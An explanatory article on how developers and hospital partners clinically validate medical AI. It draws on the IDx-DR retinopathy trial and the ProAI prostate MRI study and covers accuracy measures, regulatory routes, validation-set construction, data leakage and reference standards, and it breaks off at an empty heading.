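# Clinical Validation of Medical AI with Hospital Partners

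## What clinical validation of medical AI means

Clinical validation tests whether a medical product does what its developer claims, for the patients and users it is meant for. In medical AI, the product is usually software that takes in something hospitals already collect, such as a scan, a tissue slide or a series of blood results, and returns a diagnosis or a risk estimate. Developers seldom have patients of their own, so they test with hospital partners, which are hospitals or clinic networks that agree to supply records, clinicians or a place to run the software.

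Clinical validation of medical AI can mean anything from a developer testing software on a few hundred stored images to researchers following patients for years to see whether those whose doctors had the software fared better. Most of the difficulty is that a good score on stored images is weak evidence that patients will fare better.

### An example: software that reads retinal photographs

Diabetic retinopathy, which is damage from diabetes to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Treatment works best when doctors find the condition early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, is software that allows family doctors' practices to do the examination. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software analyzes the photographs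 without needing a clinician to look at them. Within seconds, it reports that the patient has more than mild retinopathy, that it detected none, or that the photographs are too poor to use.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy on 900 people at ten American primary care practices. A pivotal trial is the main study a developer submits to a regulator. IDx, the developer, paid for the trial, installed the equipment and defined the system's intended use as testing adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The practices supplied the patients and the camera operators, who had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

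Certified photographers took a second, more detailed set of images of each patient, and three expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote. This grading was the reference standard, the method used to determine each patient's true condition, against which the AI is scored. In many other projects, the partner hospital's own specialists provide the reference standard.

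The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, advised on the trial's design, endpoints and statistics before it began and judged the results afterwards. A contractor locked the model before the first patient enrolled, so that nobody could adjust its settings, and prevented IDx from accessing the results until the trial ended.

### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the test flags. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 participants with more than mild retinopathy, or 87%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the test clears. IDx-DR cleared 556 of the 621 participants without more than mild retinopathy, or 90%. Both figures exclude 33 people who got no result because the software rejected their photographs. Ten of them had retinopathy.

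The published sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% come from a statistical model that corrected the specificity because the study began deliberately recruiting higher-risk patients midway through. Abràmoff and colleagues compared the sensitivity with a target of 85%, but its 95% confidence interval, 81.8% to 91.2%, extends below that target. The formal hypothesis test used a lower threshold of 75%.

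Neither measure answers the question a flagged patient would ask, which is how likely it is that they have the disease. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. IDx-DR flagged 173 people with retinopathy and 65 without, so the value in this trial was 173 out of 238, about 73%. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of the people tested who are ill:

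PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and give it to 1,000 people in two different places.

| | 20% are ill | 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 10 |
| Ill patients flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Healthy patients | 800 | 990 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 of 260 = 69% | 9 of 108 = 8% |

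Both columns describe the same test. Where illness is rare, even a small error rate among healthy people can produce more false alarms than there are ill people. A developer who measures predictive value in a specialist eye clinic, where disease is common, will therefore get a higher figure than family doctors can expect. The push for higher-risk patients in the IDx-DR trial raised the predictive value slightly in this way. Among the 500 participants who joined by the ordinary route, 97 (19%) had retinopathy, and at that prevalence the published sensitivity and specificity imply a predictive value of about 69%.

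Most models produce a score rather than a yes or no, and the developer picks a threshold above which the product flags the patient. Lowering the threshold flags more patients who have the disease but also more who don't, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Anyone who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can pick the one that makes the product look best, which is why the IDx-DR trial fixed it in advance.

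Researchers report the AUC (area under the curve) to compare models without committing to a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The IDx-DR algorithm reached 0.98 in a laboratory study. But a model with a high AUC can still have a badly chosen threshold or predict risks that are badly wrong. Halving every score, for example, halves every predicted risk but leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUC does not change. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the condition occurs. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 10% risk each, about ten of them will have the condition.

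"Validation" means different things in machine learning and medicine. Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into a training set, a "validation set" for choosing the model's settings, and a "test set" for the final measurement. In medicine, validation is the final measurement. A claim of 95% accuracy "on the validation set" may therefore refer to cases kept out of training and tuning, or to cases the developer used to tune the model, where a high score is much less impressive. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, advises device makers against the machine-learning usage, and its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) repeats the advice. In the medical sense, the validation set holds cases kept out of training and tuning and used only to measure performance. The cases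 used to choose settings are called the tuning set.

### From accuracy to benefit

A developer can make four claims about a diagnostic product, each stronger than the one before:

1. It computes correctly.
2. It identifies the disease.
3. It changes what clinicians do.
4. It improves patients' health.

The idea of evaluating medical technology in levels is older than modern AI. In *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, Fryback and Thornbury (1991) sorted research on medical scans into six levels: the technical quality of the image, diagnostic accuracy, the effect on the doctor's diagnostic thinking, the effect on the treatment plan, the effect on the patient's health, and the costs and benefits to society. It is useful to separate the effects on diagnostic thinking and treatment because a scan can make a doctor surer of a diagnosis without changing the treatment. They argued that success at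 each level is necessary but not sufficient for success at the next.

Some accuracy is necessary for a product to help anyone, but the product need not be more accurate than a specialist. Suppose a perfect eye examination reaches only half of the people with diabetes. It would find half of the retinopathy cases, if people who miss the examination are as likely to have the disease as those who attend. Software that detects 87% of cases and reaches everyone would find far more.

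The regulators' own scheme, set out in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), has three parts. The first is valid clinical association, which means that the software's output corresponds to the disease. For retinopathy this is well established, because doctors have known for generations that tiny bulges and bleeds in the retinal vessels are its signs. The second, analytical validation, tests whether the software turns input into output accurately and repeatably. The third, clinical validation, tests whether using that output achieves the intended purpose in the target population and in the context of care. IMDRF recommends more scrutiny for higher-risk software, on a scale from category I, which includes software that only informs decisions about minor conditions, to category IV, for software that diagnoses or treats critical ones.

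IMDRF defines a "clinically meaningful" output by its positive impact on health, but it also accepts outcomes related to the software's function, such as diagnosis. A product that diagnoses accurately can therefore count as clinically validated even if nobody has measured whether patients did better. A buyer who reads "clinically validated" in a brochure should ask which claim the developer tested.

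### How one claim can hold while the next fails

Software can process a photograph exactly as specified and still miss the disease because the photograph is poor or shows too little of the retina. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity on laboratory images, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to newly trained camera operators and partly to a stricter reference standard, whose images covered more than twice as much of the retina. They also note that the trial enrolled patients prospectively, which leaves less room for selecting favourable cases. Accuracy can fall further when a product moves to new sites.

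A model can correctly detect a condition too late to change the patient's care, such as after the doctor has already ordered the test. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) describes this problem in the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from signs in the record that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

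Even when a model's output arrives in time, a person has to decide how to use it. *The accuracy–utility gap* (Battiato, Montoya Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue. In about 7% of consultations, wrong advice from an AI led an expert to abandon a correct assessment. That rate can't be calculated from the model's accuracy alone, because it depends on how much the experts trusted the model.

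Changing a patient's care does not always improve it. When the IDx-DR trial appeared, there was good evidence that early detection of retinopathy saves sight, but Abràmoff and colleagues noted that no comparable evidence existed for glaucoma or macular degeneration. A product that detected glaucoma accurately and sent every case to a specialist would have satisfied three of the four claims, but the fourth, that patients benefit, would have remained unproven. The case for benefit is much stronger for IDx-DR, but it is still an inference. Staff at the ten practices never saw the software's results during the trial, so the trial could not show whether anyone reached an eye specialist sooner.

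### What regulators require

A medical device can reach the American market by three routes. The most common for AI is the 510(k), in which the developer shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called its predicate. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes the standard as comparative, with clinical data "as appropriate". The route therefore does not always require a clinical trial, let alone proof that patients benefit. Mirugwe, citing a review of the FDA's 2024 authorisations, reports that 96.4% of American AI devices took this route.

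De Novo classification is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. IDx-DR took this route in April 2018, based on its accuracy trial. According to the National Law Review, once the FDA grants a De Novo request, the device can serve as a predicate for later 510(k)s. The evidence behind the first product of a kind therefore tends to set the standard for its successors. Makers of later retinal products have also run prospective studies. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review, notes that the FDA cleared a rival, EyeArt, in 2020 based on the results of a pivotal trial. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three pivotal studies of another, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

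Premarket approval is the strictest route and applies to the highest-risk devices. The developer cannot rely on a predicate. According to FDA's *Device Approvals and Clearances*, the application must contain enough valid scientific evidence to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. Even under this route, effectiveness for a diagnostic product can mean accurate diagnosis.

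In the European Union, a device needs a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that the device conforms to EU law. For most diagnostic software, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) must first review the evidence. European Commission guidance closely follows the IMDRF scheme, with headings for valid clinical association, technical performance and clinical performance. The Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation, but *SaMD Clinical Evaluation* (Chen, 2026), a consultant's guide, describes ways to assemble one without a traditional clinical trial. The EU's AI Act adds further duties but, as Mirugwe observes, does not specify trials of patient outcomes.

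In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on decision-support software, some of which is exempt from device regulation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so retinal AI did not benefit. In the same week, the agency withdrew its own version of IMDRF's 2017 document on clinical evaluation, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026). The legal standards for the three routes did not change, but developers lost an official American text that distinguished correct computation from usefulness in care.

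On 1 April the FDA refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to let developers with an earlier clearance skip the 510(k) for several types of image-reading software. The agency's most telling reason, reported by Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, was that over several years it had put on hold every 510(k) submission under one product code for computer-aided detection, in each case partly because of deficient performance testing or results. Many of those manufacturers already had an authorised product of the kind, so experience with one product evidently did not ensure that they tested the next one properly.

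Generative AI fits these routes less well because it writes free text and can answer the same question in different ways. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices. It suggests a competency assessment, which AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes as benchmarking outside the clinic followed by clinical confirmation. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the paper is not binding, since it is neither draft nor final guidance. A pilot scheme called TEMPO, which MedTech Dive describes, already lets some companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation, so patients in the pilot use the product before the FDA has judged the evidence for it.

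### Which study tests which claim

A product can therefore be sold legally with good evidence of its accuracy but no evidence of its effect on health. For pathology, Battiato and colleagues propose listing each kind of evidence beside the stronger claim that it does not prove. This method also works for diagnostic AI in general.

| Claim | Studies that test it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
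| It computes correctly | Software checks; repeated runs on the same input | Whether the output matches the disease |
| It identifies the disease | Validation sets, including cases from outside hospitals; prospective accuracy studies; silent trials | Whether anyone acts on the output |
| It changes what clinicians do | Reader studies; randomised trials that record decisions | Whether the new decisions help |
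| It improves patients' health | Randomised trials that record health outcomes | Whether the benefit carries over to other hospitals |

In a silent trial, the AI runs on data from current patients while the people treating them cannot see its output. This gives a realistic measure of accuracy but doesn't show how clinicians would respond to the AI. In a reader study, clinicians judge the same cases with and without the AI, which shows whether it changes their judgments, though usually on old cases where no patient's care depends on the answer.

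Randomised trials can show more, but only about the outcomes their designers choose to record. One trial of autonomous retinal AI, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, measured clinic productivity. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises another, in which the AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100%. Completed screening is a surrogate outcome, standing in for the sight that early treatment might save.

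## Building a validation set from hospital records

Developers use a validation set to test whether a product identifies its target disease. Hospital records are a cheap source of cases because the scans, and often the diagnoses, already exist. But a developer who has seen how a model performs on particular records can easily find reasons to leave some of them out. Careful developers therefore state the intended use first, then define which patients are eligible, draw the cases, remove any overlap with the training data, lock the model and its threshold, run the model once, and report what happened to every case.

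The FDA set out its expectations for this work in draft guidance in January 2025. The agency has made finishing the guidance a priority for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### Choosing the patients

The software's intended use determines which patients belong in the validation set. Software that reads prostate MRI scans might help a radiologist decide which men need a biopsy, or help a surgeon plan an operation on a man known to have cancer. Although the scans look alike, the two uses involve different patients, so good results in one group are weak evidence of how the software will perform in the other.

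Eligibility rules should use only information that a clinician would have when the software runs. Doctors order biopsies partly because a scan looks suspicious, so a set limited to men who later had a biopsy would leave out many men with unremarkable scans, which the software would process every day. A biopsy gives a firm diagnosis, and researchers who include men without one need another way to establish their true condition. But without these men, the test would not measure how well the software performs across the patients it is meant for.

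Once the rules are in writing, the hospital can search its records for every patient who meets them. This is safer than asking clinicians to suggest good cases, since people tend to remember the clear ones.

### Consecutive patients or an enriched set

The simplest way to draw cases is to take every eligible patient from a given period. This consecutive set has the same proportions of ill patients, early disease and awkward cases as the clinic. The disadvantage is the expert time needed for diagnosis. If 10% of patients are ill, nine-tenths of that time goes to people without the disease.

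Developers therefore often enrich the set, which means drawing ill and healthy patients separately and taking a larger share of the ill. Enrichment changes some measures and leaves others alone. Take software with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity:

| Measure | Enriched set, 50% ill | Consecutive set, 10% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 33% |
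| Negative predictive value | 89% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 81% |

Sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not depend on the mix of ill and healthy patients, but the predictive values do. (Negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not have the condition.) Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, also depends on the mix because it is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by the shares of ill and healthy patients. Calibration also gets worse, because predicted risks that are right for the clinic will look far too low in a set where half the patients are ill.

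A developer can correct the predictive values by putting the clinic's prevalence into the formula for positive predictive value, but no formula can correct a poor choice of patients within each group. If the ill patients all have large tumours and the healthy ones are young volunteers, the software has only easy distinctions to make, and sensitivity, specificity and AUC all rise. This is a spectrum effect, which Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026) discuss alongside prevalence in *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate diagnostic AI. The safest way to enrich a validation set is to take separate random samples of all the eligible ill patients and all the eligible healthy ones.

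### How many patients

The number of patients depends on how precise the answer has to be. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives a standard formula. For a 95% confidence interval that extends a distance L on either side of the expected sensitivity, the number of ill patients is:

n = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ L²

Estimating a sensitivity near 90% with a margin of 5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ill patients, or 139 after rounding up. Healthy patients don't count toward this total because sensitivity is measured only in ill patients. If 10% of eligible patients are ill, the hospital needs about 1,390 consecutive patients to find 139 ill ones. An enriched set of 139 ill and 139 healthy patients would estimate sensitivity just as precisely, and would give the same margin for a specificity near 90%. Halving the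 margin requires four times as many patients.

Some methods give larger sample sizes. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a guide to testing for an inherited enzyme deficiency, lists 158 affected patients for the same sensitivity and margin, or 1,580 patients in total at 10% prevalence.

The sample-size formula is easy to apply to the wrong group. *Diagnostic accuracy of limited gastric biopsy strategies for detecting premalignant gastric lesions* planned for 278 patients in total, but during revision it emerged that the formula had given the number needed with lesions. Correcting the inputs lowered that number to 196, which meant about 784 patients in total. The study had 74 with lesions, so its margin of error was about 8 percentage points instead of 5.

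The sample size should also be the number of patients, not images. Ten scans of one person carry much less information than one scan each of ten people, and treating them as equal makes the confidence interval too narrow.

A sample large enough to estimate overall sensitivity may be too small to estimate it in a subgroup. If only 20 of the 139 ill patients are women and the software flags 18 of them, its sensitivity in women is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70% to 97%. To estimate sensitivity within 5 percentage points for women and men separately, the developer needs 139 ill patients of each sex. Under the FDA draft, a developer who makes a specific claim about a subgroup should have adequate statistical power to support it. Otherwise, the developer should include a reasonable number of patients from each subgroup and report results by sex, age, race, hospital and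 equipment, among other things.

### Four ways to hold cases back

Developers usually have one pool of records and must decide which to keep out of training. They can hold back random images, or all records from certain patients, from certain hospitals, or from after a certain date.

| Basis of the split | Problems it can detect | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | Memorising individual images | Recognising patients from their other images |
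| Patient | Failure on new patients from the same hospital and period | Dependence on that hospital or period |
| Date | Failure after changes in equipment, staff or patients | Dependence on that hospital |
| Hospital | Dependence on the development hospital's equipment, patients or habits | Later changes at any hospital |

If each patient has only one image, the first two methods are the same. A split by date needs an extra check for patients who returned after the cut-off, since their earlier scans may be in the training data. Developers can also combine methods, for example by testing on recent patients from a hospital that took no part in development.

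Testing a model on data from hospitals left out of its training is usually the hardest test, because a model can pick up shortcuts that work only where it was trained, such as the marks of a particular scanner. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a meta-analysis, found a pooled sensitivity of 94% in 14 studies with internal test sets but 85% in 16 studies with external ones. Specificity was almost the same, at 91% and 92%. These were different studies of different products, so the type of test set may not explain the whole gap in sensitivity.

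The FDA draft says that test data should generally come from different sites from the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. Data from a single hospital can be a useful start, but the agency generally considers them inadequate for showing that the patients represent those who will use the product.

### When one patient's scans fall on both sides

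Leakage occurs when information from the validation set reaches the model during development. The most familiar cause is splitting images at random when each patient has many.

In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) trained models to distinguish 100 people with Alzheimer's disease from 100 healthy people. A brain MRI is a stack of slices, and neighbouring slices of the same head look nearly identical. When the researchers kept all of a person's slices in either the training set or the test set, one type of model classified about 66% of slices correctly. When they split the slices at random, so that one person's slices could end up in both sets, the figure rose to about 97%.

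The higher score came from matching slices to people. A model that has learned from one slice that a head belongs to an Alzheimer's patient can give the same answer for another slice of that head without detecting any sign of the disease. Yagis and colleagues confirmed this by randomly assigning diagnoses to the 200 people, which left nothing medical to learn. Models still scored about 95% with shuffled slices, but only about 50%, the level of chance, when the split was by person. Small datasets made the problem worse. With only 34 people, accuracy was about 99% with shuffled slices but between 54% and 58% on new people. The researchers also identified nine published studies with clear leakage, all of which had reported accuracy above 90%.

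The size of the inflation depends on how hard the task is. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage*, studied optical coherence tomography, which produces cross-sectional images of tissue. On one retinal dataset, a random split raised accuracy from 60% to 90%. On a breast-tissue dataset, where the model was already about 94% accurate on new patients, a random split raised accuracy only to 98%. In one version of a popular public retinal dataset, the supplied training and test sets overlapped by 92%. A model scored 91% with the supplied split and 67% after Tampu and colleagues split the images by patient.

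The remedy is to assign every patient to one side of the split before doing anything else, which often takes little work. The US National Institutes of Health malaria dataset contains 27,558 images of blood cells from about 200 patients' slides, and every filename includes the slide's identifier. Even so, according to *MalariaNet*, researchers commonly split the dataset cell by cell. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of AI for dental X-rays, could confirm a split by patient in only four of 16 publications.

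Information from the validation set can leak into training even when the data are split by patient. This happens if a developer adjusts image brightness using the average of the whole collection, or picks the most informative blood tests using everyone's diagnoses. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends fitting all such steps on the training data alone, and keeping duplicates and altered copies of an image on the same side of the split.

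Finding duplicates takes more than comparing filenames. *ReuScope* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) audited a public collection of images from swallowed capsule cameras. The organisers had described removing duplicates, but the audit found 216 groups of identical files that spanned the training and validation sets. Checking filenames would have missed 45 of these groups. The largest source had no identical files shared between the two sets, but all 41 of its videos supplied frames to both. For a typical validation frame, the closest training frame was the next one in the video.

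Developers can't easily work out afterwards how much leakage raised a score. When Choi and colleagues removed this source from the training data, along with five similar images, balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers, averaged across the ten types of finding) fell from 82.5% to 61.2%. But this drop does not measure the inflation, because the removal also took away legitimate training examples from that source. On validation images from the other sources, the same models did slightly better than before. A developer who discovers leakage should therefore build a clean set instead of trying to subtract the error.

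When a product is built on a pre-trained model, the developer also needs to check whether the model's original training data included any of the public images planned for testing. The FDA draft asks developers to specify the dataset used for pre-training.

### Locking the model and running it once

Before the test, the developer freezes everything that can change an output, including the model's weights, the steps that prepare each image, the rule for rejecting poor images and the threshold for flagging a patient. The developer chooses the threshold using the tuning set. In its draft, the FDA asks for a version history so that reviewers can tell which version the developer tested and whether anyone adjusted it after seeing the test data.

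Someone other than the developer can then run the model. In *EDIT-B consortium*, a study of a machine-learning blood test for bipolar disorder at four European clinical sites, an outside laboratory processed the samples and ran the test without knowing the clinicians' diagnoses. The clinicians did not know the test results either.

*Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) says that a test dataset may be used only once, on a finished product. Using the dataset to choose between models can inflate the result even if nobody trains on its cases. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a model, each with a true sensitivity of 85%, and tests them all on the same 139 ill patients. By chance, the measured sensitivities will vary with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the 20 will score about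 91% on average, so a developer who reports that score will overstate the model's sensitivity by about six points.

When developers use each validation result to guide the next version, they keep changes that raised the score, some of which helped only with the patients in the validation set. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls this adaptive overfitting. *Towards Launching AI Algorithms for Cellular Pathology into Clinical & Pharmaceutical Orbits* (2021) recommends testing on additional unseen data after any retuning, though it notes that such data can be scarce.

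There is evidence that the danger is sometimes small. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two popular collections of everyday images, after years of heavy reuse. Scores generally dropped on the new images, but models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one, and the researchers found little or no overfitting from reuse. As the title suggests, similar models make similar errors, so trying many of them is less likely to produce a high score by chance than trying my 20 unrelated versions. But those test sets contain at least 10,000 images each, and chance can affect scores much more in a medical set with 139 ill patients.

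A custodian, such as the hospital or a university, can protect a validation set by keeping the cases and running the submitted software on them, so that the developer never sees individual errors. A sealed test platform in Britain's National Health Service works this way. The organisers of the capsule-camera competition used a weaker version, releasing the official test images but withholding the diagnoses until the evaluation was over.

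The custodian can also limit how often developers submit a model and how much they learn each time. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops procedures of this kind for small medical datasets. If the custodian answers only "pass" or "fail", each submission can lead to only two possible next models, so a plan for five rounds can involve at most 31 different models (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16). A statistician can set a pass mark strict enough to account for all 31. Reporting exact scores would allow far more possible models and make this correction much harder.

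The simplest way to protect the validation set is to refresh it with new cases. Hospitals see new patients every week, and a custodian can add their records to the set or build a new set from them. The old cases are still useful for tuning later versions of the model.

### Accounting for every case

Removing cases after the sample is drawn usually makes a product look better. The 87% sensitivity in the IDx-DR trial excludes the ten people with retinopathy whose photographs the software rejected. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity to 173 out of 208, or 83%. That figure may be too low if the clinic sends everyone with unusable photographs to a specialist, so a good report gives both.

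Dropping difficult cases has a similar effect. Suppose that 80 of 100 ill patients have obvious disease and 20 have borderline disease, and that the software flags 95% of the obvious cases and 60% of the borderline ones. Its sensitivity is 88%. If the researchers exclude the borderline patients because the experts could not agree about them, the measured sensitivity rises to 95%. The review of AI for dental X-rays found that nearly all the studies had excluded images for poor quality, which made their test sets easier than routine practice.

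Under the FDA draft, developers may clean training data by removing incorrect or incomplete records, but they should process test data only as the product would in use. If the product automatically rejects blurred images, it may also do so in the test, and the developer reports how many it rejected. Researchers should not delete blurred images by hand, because that will not happen in the clinic. Developers should also provide a table accounting for every enrolled patient.

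The results should include four counts: ill patients flagged, ill patients missed, healthy patients flagged and healthy patients cleared. Readers can use them to calculate most other measures and adjust the predictive values for their own clinic. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a systematic review, found that many studies did not report enough to reconstruct these counts. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah et al., 2025) lists minimum reporting criteria.

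### The ProAI prostate study

*Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ProAI, software that estimates a man's risk of having a prostate cancer serious enough to need treatment. The study compared ProAI with radiologists' scores on PI-RADS, a five-point scale of suspicion for prostate MRI. It reports a total of 7,849 examinations, but most were not used to test the software on patients from new hospitals.

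| Source | Examinations | Role | ProAI AUC | PI-RADS AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changhai Hospital in Shanghai and PI-CAI, a public dataset | 4,294 | Training | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Changhai Hospital and PI-CAI | 478 | Internal validation | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Five other hospitals | 839 | External validation | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| TCIA, a public archive | 260 | External validation | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The remaining 1,978 examinations come from a later prospective phase at Changhai. Sources not used in development therefore supplied 1,099 examinations, or 14% of the total. By contrast, *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025) reports that the team behind another prostate product validated it on a separate dataset from different British hospitals.

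ProAI scored higher at the five outside hospitals than in internal validation, which is unusual. The radiologists' scores also rose, from 0.85 to 0.93, so the outside cases were probably easier. Two of the five hospitals contributed only 41 and 51 patients. At the smaller one, ProAI flagged 10 of 12 men with significant cancer, which is compatible with a true sensitivity between about 55% and 95%.

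For each dataset, Wu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on that same dataset, instead of locking one in advance. A hospital installing ProAI could not do this, because it would need a threshold before knowing who had cancer. The choice also complicates the comparison with radiologists, for whom the researchers used a fixed cut-off of 3 on the PI-RADS scale. Across the five hospitals, ProAI classified 88% of men correctly and PI-RADS 79%, but their AUCs were equal. Much of ProAI's advantage in accuracy came from the choice of threshold, which produced fewer false alarms than PI-RADS but missed 36 of the 355 significant cancers, while the radiologists' scores missed eight.

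Patient selection made the retrospective sets different from the clinic. The stated criteria required a biopsy or prostate removal and excluded poor or incomplete scans, although 8% to 27% of patients at the outside hospitals had follow-up instead of a tissue diagnosis. At those hospitals, 42% of patients had significant cancer, compared with a confirmed 23% in the prospective phase. At a prevalence of 23%, the positive predictive value measured at the outside hospitals would fall from 83% to about 67%, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The TCIA results include all 260 men for PI-RADS but leave out eight for ProAI. Six of those eight had significant cancer, and counting them as missed would reduce ProAI's sensitivity from 75% to 72%.

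The prospective phase added consecutive new patients and tested the software in daily work. From July to December 2023, two radiologists read each of 927 examinations in the usual way. From January to June 2024, ProAI sorted 1,051 examinations by risk, and a single senior radiologist read the 676 it rated low. This saved the hospital 676 of the 2,102 readings it would have needed with two radiologists per examination, or 32%. The sensitivity of the radiologists' scores rose from 92% to 97%, and specificity rose from 75% to 88%.

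These figures are for radiologists working with ProAI at the hospital that had supplied most of its training data. Only 43% of the men had a tissue diagnosis, so cancers among the others may have gone uncounted. Because the two groups came from different half-years, changes in staff or patients could explain some of the improvement.

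## How partner clinicians establish the correct diagnosis

Researchers can seldom be certain of every patient's true condition. In the ProAI study, for example, some men had no tissue diagnosis. When the reference standard is wrong about a patient, a correct answer from the software counts as an error.

### Where the diagnosis can come from

A biopsy or laboratory result is usually the most direct evidence of disease. A pathologist examining prostate tissue doesn't depend on the MRI scan that the software reads, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. But a biopsy needle can miss a small tumour, and pathologists disagree about borderline tissue. For such cases, the review *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests a consensus of several experts, further laboratory tests or the patient's eventual outcome. *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, by Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues,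 points out that laboratory results also contain errors, because they vary with how staff handle and analyse the samples.

A more detailed scan can also serve as the standard. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026) checked two commercial products for chest X-rays against CT scans of the same patients. CT showed 783 nodules (small spots that are occasionally cancer), but the radiologists judged that 588 of them (75%) were not visible on the X-rays, and the researchers excluded these when calculating sensitivity. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring how well software reads X-rays, especially as most were under 6 mm, which the researchers considered too small to matter clinically. But a product could reach 100% sensitivity by this method while finding only a quarter of the nodules on CT.

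Researchers can also wait and see what happens to the patient. *Symptom checkers*, a review of apps that advise people about their symptoms, calls this a "delayed-type reference standard", in which a panel of clinicians looks back after a set period and decides what was wrong. Follow-up can reveal a disease that everyone missed at first, and it works for people who never had a biopsy. But it is slow, and some patients drop out of contact. It can also mislead, because a cancer that appears two years later may not have existed on the day of the scan.

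When no single test can establish the diagnosis, researchers often ask a panel of experts to diagnose the patient from their history, scans and blood tests. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* reviewed 318 studies that did this, 31% of which tested software. Panels take a lot of expert time, and the experts may all share a mistaken belief.

The easiest standard to obtain is the report that a doctor wrote when treating the patient. That doctor may have known things about the patient that a panel will never learn, but the report is usually one person's opinion, written to guide care rather than to answer a research question. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* used signed CT reports to score chest X-ray software. The researchers counted a finding as present even if the radiologist called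 it only "probable", "possible" or "not excludable". Counting such findings as absent could have changed the measured sensitivity.

Software can also extract the labels from reports. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* used language models and text-matching rules to turn radiologists' reports into labels for testing a commercial product. This makes very large validation sets practical, but every error in the reports carries over to the labels, and the extraction can add more. A program might label "no sign of pneumothorax" as a collapsed lung, or mark a finding as absent because the radiologist thought it too familiar to mention. A careful hospital partner will have experts check a random sample of the labels against both the images and the reports.

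### How a panel reaches a diagnosis

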